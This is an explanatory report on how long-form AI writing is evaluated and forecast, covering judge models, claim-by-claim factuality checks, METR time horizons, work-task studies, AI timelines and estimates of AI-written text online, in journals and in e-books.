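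Judges also miss more contradictions as stories get longer. When Wan and Chen had their judge read complete stories from an early version of their pipeline, it reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest but had only two and a half times as many reported contradictions, so they looked the most consistent when the count was divided by length.

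Wan and Chen's solution was to give the judge the whole story but ask only for contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, so it searches about the same amount of text for new errors at every length. With this method, the error rates of their two pipelines changed little between 20,000 and 100,000 words, which fits the assumption of a constant rate better than the raw counts do.

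They also planted 120 contradictions to test whether the judge could connect passages that were far apart. The judge reported all of them, including some with about 101,000 words between the two statements. A weaker judge had found 93% in the shorter stories and 53% in the longer ones. The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the judge might still miss a subtle inconsistency in a character's motives. It also reported too many errors, flagging some kind of error in 79% of the inserted passages that contained no contradiction, mostly because the insertion itself interrupted the style.

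### Judging whether the writing is good

A story without contradictions can still be dull. Wan and Chen measured quality with WritingBench, a benchmark in which a judge model writes five criteria for each request, then scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion. For a story required to be all dialogue, one criterion was whether the text contained any narration, and another was how gradually the conversation revealed a stranger's purpose.

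GPT-5.6 Luna scored 9.2 for 10,000-word stories written in one call and 9.2 for 100,000-word stories written with the NSTAgent pipeline. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 8.7 and 9.2, respectively. By this measure, the stories ten times longer were no worse. But scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell a competent novel from an excellent one, and no human rated these stories.

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also belongs to the same model family as one of the writers. Wan and Chen warn that it may favour that writer, though it gave GPT-5.6 Luna the higher score for stories written in one call. Adding a judge from another company reduces the risk of favouritism, but models trained on much of the same web text may favour the same stock phrases and plots.

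Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared judge models with human experts on texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens. Given pairs of creative texts, six judge models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, picked the one that people preferred between 51% and 64% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. The creative texts averaged only about 3,500 tokens, so the models had trouble judging even a single chapter.

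Giving the judge written criteria didn't reliably help. On scientific surveys, criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement with experts about structure from 42% to 72% but lowered its agreement about content from 33% to 20%. A reference answer, which a novel doesn't have, helped much more when the judge had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right result. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 50% to 79% and GPT-5.2's from 71% to 82%.

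Human ratings are an alternative, but they are hard to combine across studies. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long-form text and found that the qualities rated varied widely. Only 13 of the papers were about story generation, and many of those rated coherence. Human evaluations of complete machine-written books are even rarer, and without them it is hard to know what a WritingBench score of 9.2 means for someone reading a whole book.

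### Checking a report claim by claim

A factual report can be consistent throughout and wrong throughout. The usual test of accuracy splits the text into single claims and checks each one. Suppose a report on a company named Alder says, "It opened in Leeds in 1987 and employs 400 people." A model would turn this into three claims:

- Alder opened in Leeds.
- Alder opened in 1987.
- Alder employs 400 people.

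*MaxIM* (2026), a paper on summarisation, gives a model typical instructions for splitting a text into claims. Each claim must be a complete sentence that states one fact and uses names instead of pronouns, and the model must include every fact. A second model then compares each claim with the source. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the second model labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts in the claim's favour.

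Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this method to open-ended questions in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their test set, LongFact, contains 2,280 questions that call for long answers and cover 38 topics. Their checker, SAFE, splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence on each one and checks whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

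An answer with a single true claim would have perfect precision, so the score also has to reward coverage. If S claims have support, N don't, and a reader wants about K facts, then

precision = S / (S + N)
recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set at 64, an answer with 64 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones scores 0.96, while an answer with 20 supported claims and no errors scores 0.48. Someone who needs a short, reliable answer would prefer the second. As in the ConStory-Bench ranking, a longer text can score higher despite its mistakes, though here adding supported claims beyond K doesn't earn extra credit for length.

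Later work measured how well models carry out each step, and splitting the text into claims appears to be the easy one. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Deciding which claims can be checked is harder. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with a simple prompt, Gemini 3 Pro was 82% accurate on single claims and GPT-5.2 was 75% accurate. Checkable and uncheckable claims were weighted equally, so guessing would give 50%. On whole sentences, Gemini 3 Pro's best result was only 0.3 percentage points above GPT-5.2's.

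Even a good automated checker produces many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose a report has 300 claims, 15 of them false, and the checker classifies about 95% of both the true and the false ones correctly. It would flag about 14 false claims and about 14 true ones. An editor would have to look into 28 claims to find 14 errors, and would probably still miss one. That is much less work than checking all 300, but the editor can't delete every flagged claim, because about half of them are true.

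When claims are checked separately, each claim in a long report is no harder to check than one in a short report. But this method misses faults that no single claim contains, such as omissions or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a recall measure that accounts for how important each fact is. Without such a measure, the report on Alder could pass every check without mentioning that the company is about to close.

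## Trend measurements and forecasts of how fast the tasks grow

To see how fast models improve, researchers have to give the same test to models from different years. Benchmarks of long documents are too recent for that, and switching judges can change their error rates sixfold. Output length is also a poor measure, because training on a few thousand examples can sharply increase it. The best-known long-running measurements use software tasks and express a model's ability in hours of human work. The closest equivalent for text is a study of thousands of ordinary work tasks, with answers of up to 700 words.

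### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The lengths of the tasks come from timing people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model attempts every task several times,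 and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, a model has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a 20-hour task. Real curves can be about this shallow. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

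A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon also isn't the time a model spends working. Adding small jobs together doesn't lengthen the horizon, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, a book of 40 unconnected chapters is a chapter-length task done 40 times, while a novel is a longer task because its later chapters have to be consistent with the earlier ones.

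### Doubling times

In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

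A June 2026 study of models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning found much slower growth, with a doubling time of 373 days. To compare these rates, convert a doubling time of d days into a yearly factor:

growth per year = 2^(365/d)

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
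| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Answers without written reasoning | 373 days | 2-fold |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 13 hours at the slowest of METR's rates and to about 300 hours at the fastest. The last row suggests that much of the recent growth depends on models reasoning in writing before they answer. This fits the running-total experiment, in which reasoning greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

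Some of the speed-up in the January update came from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. But growth was also faster in later years on the old tasks, with doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

### How far to trust the numbers

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimates the rest. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

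Estimates of long horizons can be highly uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate fell to about seven hours when METR excluded tasks with public instructions, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of those tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR consistently overestimates how long tasks take, every horizon is too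 long, but the growth from one model to the next stays about the same.

A tenfold increase in time horizon can require more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty generally rose with the time humans needed, but it barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

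Nguyen and Fithian's result is more of a problem for forecasts than for the growth measured so far. When they plotted the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, they got almost the same picture as METR's chart. But forecasts extend to tasks longer than those in the current set, where difficulty could level off again or rise sharply.

Models also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports coding agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that OpenAI expected to take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. These results put the 50% horizon in October at roughly two to four hours, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was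 12 hours.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data of this kind, that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. The OpenAI figures support the first claim, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since a company's tasks can be harder for a model than benchmark tasks of the same length.

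METR has since tried to include messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of recent public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and some call for judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like writing a report than fixing a program is, because no automatic test can settle whether the result is good.

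### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the closest measure for text. The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and kept tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 turned each task into short, self-contained examples, and 41 models from June 2023 to August 2025 wrote answers.

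People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that they came from AI. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. The data cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

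On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' rate of acceptable answers rose steadily from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if that pace continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. For answers better than an average worker's, they project 78% to 91%.

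The projection extends the trend in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rough version needs only the two rounded success rates:

1. A success rate of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, and 70% has log-odds of 0.85.
2. The gain is 0.44 in 15 months, or about 0.35 a year.
3. From the third quarter of 2025 to early 2030 is about 4.5 years, which adds 1.59 and brings the log-odds to 2.44.
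4. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2.44)), or about 92%.

Extending the percentages in a straight line would add eight points a year and reach an impossible 106%. On the log-odds scale, a constant yearly gain adds fewer percentage points as the success rate approaches 100%. Mertens and colleagues got similar projections from another curve that flattens near the top. They regard their figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

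The study provides little evidence about long documents. Mertens and colleagues told the models to write no more than 700 words so that the raters wouldn't have too much to read, and 84% of answers were under 600. Each example also contained all the information needed, so the models didn't have to do the research that most reports require. A 70% success rate is also a modest standard for work that nobody checks. In the study's model of the data, the task length manageable at an 80% success rate never exceeded about five minutes.

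The share of acceptable answers also varied across the 22 occupational groups, from 50% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. It was 57% in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media.

### Why one method shows steep growth and the other a steady rise

Both groups fit logistic curves relating success rate to task length. METR fixes the success rate and estimates how long the tasks can be, while Mertens and colleagues prefer to fix the length and estimate how often the model succeeds. Since only task length can grow without limit, the same improvement can look explosive on a chart of task length and gradual on a chart of success rate.

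The curves also have very different slopes. According to Mertens and colleagues, making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08 in METR's data but by only 0.27 in their own. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore fall to 34% on tasks ten times as long in METR's data, and to 53% in theirs.

A flat curve makes doubling times misleading. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 60% to 70%. The same improvement increases the task length it can manage at 60% by a factor of 2.6 with METR's slope, but by a factor of about 43 with the flatter slope. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months from their data, equivalent to 22-fold growth a year, but they warn against relying on it. If a curve were almost level, a barely noticeable improvement would give an extremely short doubling time.

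The kind of task probably explains much of the difference in slope. A program with one serious bug fails its test, so a longer task brings more chances to fail, as in the step-accuracy formula. But a manager may accept a memo with a weak paragraph. Some work tasks also take hours of gathering information and thinking but produce only a single page, so for these tasks more hours of human work don't mean more text in which to make mistakes.

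Mertens and colleagues checked two other explanations for the difference in slope. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

A long report resembles both kinds of task in some ways. Readers forgive a clumsy sentence, but a wrong figure early on can undermine every conclusion that depends on it. The curve for long reports may therefore lie between the two, but neither study tested long reports.

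### What AI researchers expected

Before these measurements existed, forecast dates came mainly from expert opinion. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when various tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. For the two writing tasks, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors by 2026, and a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list by 2049.

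AI could write the school essay about three years before 2026, the year by which the researchers had given it an even chance of doing so. ChatGPT was writing school essays for the public by the end of 2022, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. A newly generated essay also usually passes plagiarism detectors, because they look for matches with existing text. An even chance by 2026 allows for an earlier date, so this one case doesn't show that the researchers were generally too cautious.

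The novel is harder to score. A bestseller list counts sales, which depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing as well as the writing, and an author who used a model may not admit it. Pipelines can already produce novel-length stories, but their high ratings come from judge models, whose ratings of creative writing often differ from people's. If progress continues at roughly the measured rates, the forecast of 2049 is probably much too late.

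Later surveys show that expert opinion can change quickly. In 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. By the time Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, ChatGPT had been released and the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

### Forecasts from the trends

Forecasters who used METR's measurements have also been surprised. In January, a METR researcher on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The researcher then guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours, if it could be measured.

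Horizons that long may not mean much, according to the same post. An hour of debugging is hard to share because each step depends on the one before, but a project that takes months can usually be divided among different people. If models can manage the parts and keep good records, they may be able to complete projects of almost any size without a much longer horizon. Story pipelines already work this way, and their failures, such as the bishop whose name changed, show the limits of the records.

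The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, has moved away from time horizons over the past year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still called them the best single piece of evidence about when AI would take over coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

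By August, the same three forecasters favoured estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that no one knows what horizon a model would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend will accelerate, and that assumption can change the forecast greatly.

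In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts much earlier. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, presumably including writing a report or a book, before 2028.

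The forecasters' biggest single reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The forecasters infer from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

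Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The estimate also relies on scores from well-specified tests, and models do best on that kind of work.

The AI Futures Project and MIT FutureTech differ mainly over whether AI will speed up its own development. Mertens and colleagues at MIT assume that progress continues at its recent pace, and they consider even that optimistic. Their extended trend reaches near-perfect success rates at the quality of an average worker around 2035. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect each generation of models to help build the next one faster, which could bring that date forward by many years. The MIT data include no models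 after August 2025, so they can't show whether the acceleration at Anthropic has reached ordinary writing tasks.

### Falling cost

The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster than most of these measures of ability have risen. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, it gives the example of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science. The cost of doing so fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

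NSTAgent, the pipeline that keeps a structured record, produced a 100,000-word story for $1.32. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same story would cost about 10 cents a year later, and $1.32 would pay for it plus a dozen more drafts or rounds of checking at about 10 cents each. The 13-fold rate is an average for benchmarks, which mostly require short answers, so it may not hold for long stories.

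## Counts of machine-written text on the web, in journals and in books

By August 2026, about a quarter of pages on the open web contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was about nine in ten among new biomedical papers at the end of 2025, and more than half among new e-books on Amazon in 2025. These figures are estimates, because authors rarely disclose how they produced a text. Most of them also count pages that a model wrote from a one-line request together with pages whose author used a model to correct the grammar.

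*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) describes two ways to estimate how much text is machine-written. Researchers can examine documents one at a time for signs of machine writing, usually with a program called a detector. They can also compare how often certain words occur in a whole body of text before and after chatbots became common, without judging any single document.

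### Detectors and their errors

A detector estimates whether a text was written by a language model. Many detectors are classifiers trained on texts of known origin. The company Pangram makes such detectors, and most of the studies below use them, so a flaw in Pangram's method would affect several counts. Binoculars, a free detector, needs no labelled examples. It measures a text's perplexity, adjusted for how much two language models' predictions differ, and treats unusually predictable text as a sign of machine writing.

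Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share of a collection includes both correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

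true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 10% of a collection, the true share of AI texts is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9.1%. In a collection of 1,000 texts, about 91 would be AI texts, and the detector would flag 82 of them and 18 of the 909 human texts.

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in this example, but often they don't. With a specificity of 90%, the same flagged share would mean that the collection contained no AI text. With a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of only 50%, the true share would be about 17%. The correction therefore depends on accurate error rates, and rates measured on tidy test essays may not hold for real web pages.

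### A quarter of the open web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They don't report generated and edited text separately. Their count is the largest, covering 5.1 million such pages from January 2019 to August 2026. The pages came from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly archives the public web.

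The share's growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year between January 2025 and August 2026.

To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from those years, although they had set it to flag only 1% of human text in a standard test set. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. The researchers therefore estimated specificity separately by language, page length and type of site. Their statistical model corrects each group's count using the same logic as the formula above.

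Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written, so the researchers used collections of test texts. Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI-generated English texts in one collection but only 36% of the non-English ones in another. The non-English estimate is therefore nearly three times the flagged share, and it relies on test texts generated by models from 2023. The researchers also ran Binoculars on the English and bilingual pages, but their fitted model suggests that it did little better than chance there, so the overall result depends mostly on Open Pangram.

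| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 50 to 149 words | 15.2% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |

The study sorts sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to each one. The top tier contains about 900 sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. These two tiers account for 79% of the rise in machine-written text since December 2021, but largely because they contain 71% of the pages. The share of machine-written text rose by 24 percentage points in these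 tiers and by 16 points in the other four combined.

Longer pages contain AI text about twice as often as shorter ones. Part of that difference may come from the method, because detectors tend to miss more AI text in short passages and the study assumes equal sensitivity at every length. The longest category also starts at 300 words, so it groups pages of a few paragraphs with 20,000-word reports. The study leaves out most social media posts and anything inside an app or behind a login.

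### A much lower estimate for English pages

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, puts the machine-written share of English-language pages at 10% in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages a month later is more than three times as high, although both studies used Common Crawl and the same open Pangram detector.

Pew did not correct for detector error, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Its version of the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of AI text, the correction would raise Pew's estimate from 10% to only about 13%. The corrected estimate would reach 33% only if the detector missed more than 70% of AI text. Pew's version may well miss more than the other study's does, because Pew set a stricter threshold for flagging a page. Pew also doesn't report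 a minimum page length, so its sample may include more very short pages, which contain AI text less often.

The machine-written share of English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but both studies find that it has kept rising since ChatGPT came out.

### A flat share of new articles

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated between January 2020 and March 2026. The share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated was about 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. It then levelled off, staying close to 50% for five quarters and ending at 49.9% in early 2026.

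Graphite classifies an article as "primarily AI-generated" if detectors find that most of its text is AI-written or AI-assisted, so the category includes some edited text, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, each of which flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. They also missed fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Correcting for these error rates only lowers the AI-generated share from 49.9% to about 49.6%. But Graphite didn't test the detectors on AI drafts that people had rewritten, which are probably harder to detect.

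Graphite measures the share of AI text among new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measure it among all the pages in a snapshot, many of which are older than ChatGPT. Suppose an archive starts with 100 human-written pages and gains 20 a year, half of them written by AI. After one year, 10 of its 120 pages are by AI, or 8%. After three years, 30 of its 160 pages are, or 19%. The share among all pages keeps rising even though the share among new pages stays at 50%.

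Pew found the same difference in the July 2026 snapshot, where 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI writing or editing, compared with 10% of all pages. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

A flat share of new pages doesn't explain why growth in the AI share of the whole web has sped up. In the example above, that share rises by 8 points in the first year and by less than 5 in the third. Growth probably sped up partly because Graphite's share was still climbing in 2023 and 2024, so fewer AI pages were joining the web then. The rest of the acceleration could come from more new pages or from owners using AI to rewrite old ones. AI may also have kept spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shop listings, company home pages and anything not in English.

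Graphite says that AI articles largely don't appear in Google, and suspects that growth stopped because they do poorly in search results. For *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) searched Bing for 2,000 titles of how-to articles and classified about 10,200 of the sites that came up, using at least 15 pages from each. About 10% were mostly machine-written, but these didn't rank significantly lower than the others. The share was only 4.3% in a random sample of sites from 2020 to 2025, but it was also 10% among those that Common Crawl first visited in 2024 or 2025, so Bing may simply have returned newer sites.

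### Word frequencies in research papers

Language models use some words more often than human authors do. In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used 379 such words to estimate how many biomedical papers involved AI, based on 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. The words range from rare ones such as "delves" to very common ones such as "these".

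For each word, the researchers extended its trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often it would appear without AI. They expected "these" to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. If people wrote as before, AI must have affected at least the extra 17%. A stricter calculation raises this minimum, because some of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway:

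share with AI use ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%

This is the same formula as the correction for detectors. The word acts as a crude detector with a specificity of 67%, because 67% of abstracts by people wouldn't contain it. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted abstracts contain it, so the formula assumes a sensitivity of 100%. A lower sensitivity would mean a higher true share, so the result is a minimum.

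Counting a single word misses most AI use, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. They chose the set that gave the highest minimum estimate of AI use without too much statistical noise. In simulations with known amounts of AI use, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true amount.

| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
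|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passage from the full paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers with signs of AI writing or editing anywhere in the text. One polished paragraph can be enough, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the text AI wrote. Random passages show signs less than half as often as whole papers do, though the rate for passages probably understates AI use somewhat because a short passage has less room for the telltale words. Signs appeared in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

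Much of this use may be for help with English. In 2025, the estimate was 37% for papers whose first author worked in a mainly English-speaking country and 72% for the rest. Of the 20 countries examined, South Korea had the highest share, at 85%, and the UK had the lowest, at 28%. The method can't distinguish between using a model to translate a finished draft and using it to make up the discussion.

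The estimate also depends on a prediction of what human vocabulary would have been without AI, which becomes less reliable each year after 2022. People who read a lot of AI text may start using its characteristic words, which would make the estimate too high. Others avoid those words. Gray reports that several well-known markers suddenly stopped spreading in spring 2024, just after studies had publicised them, while less well-known ones kept increasing.

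Gray's own estimate for 2024 is much lower, at more than 10% of papers in all fields. It's based on the share of papers containing at least two of eight marker words, which was about 12 percentage points higher than past trends predicted. Colour words such as "red" and "blue" showed almost no change, so changes in the database can't explain the increase. But Gray counts only the extra papers, like the 17% in the example of "these", and many AI-assisted papers won't contain two of the eight words. Surveys are closer to the higher estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing.

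### Newspapers

Newspapers seem to use far less AI text than journals do. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Jenna Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. Detectors found AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly in small local papers.

Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in opinion articles in an earlier study, *Echoes of Automation*. They counted an article only if at least two of three detectors classified it as AI-generated, so their figures are closer to a count of articles written by AI than of articles edited with it. From 2020–2022 to 2023–2024, the share rose about tenfold in local papers and almost ninefold in college papers, but changed much less at major outlets. The shares started near zero, so the increases are smaller than these multiples suggest. In a second set, which included radio and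 broadcast outlets, some of the flagged items were weather forecasts and other templates that may not have involved language models.

In the flagged opinion articles, the first 40% of the text was the most likely to be AI-generated and the last 20% the least likely. Ansari and colleagues take this to mean that writers use a model to get started and then write the ending themselves.

### New e-books on Amazon

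Book releases are the closest thing to a count of long-form AI generation. In the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate that Amazon released ten million English-language e-books between 2020 and 2025. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, monthly releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025.

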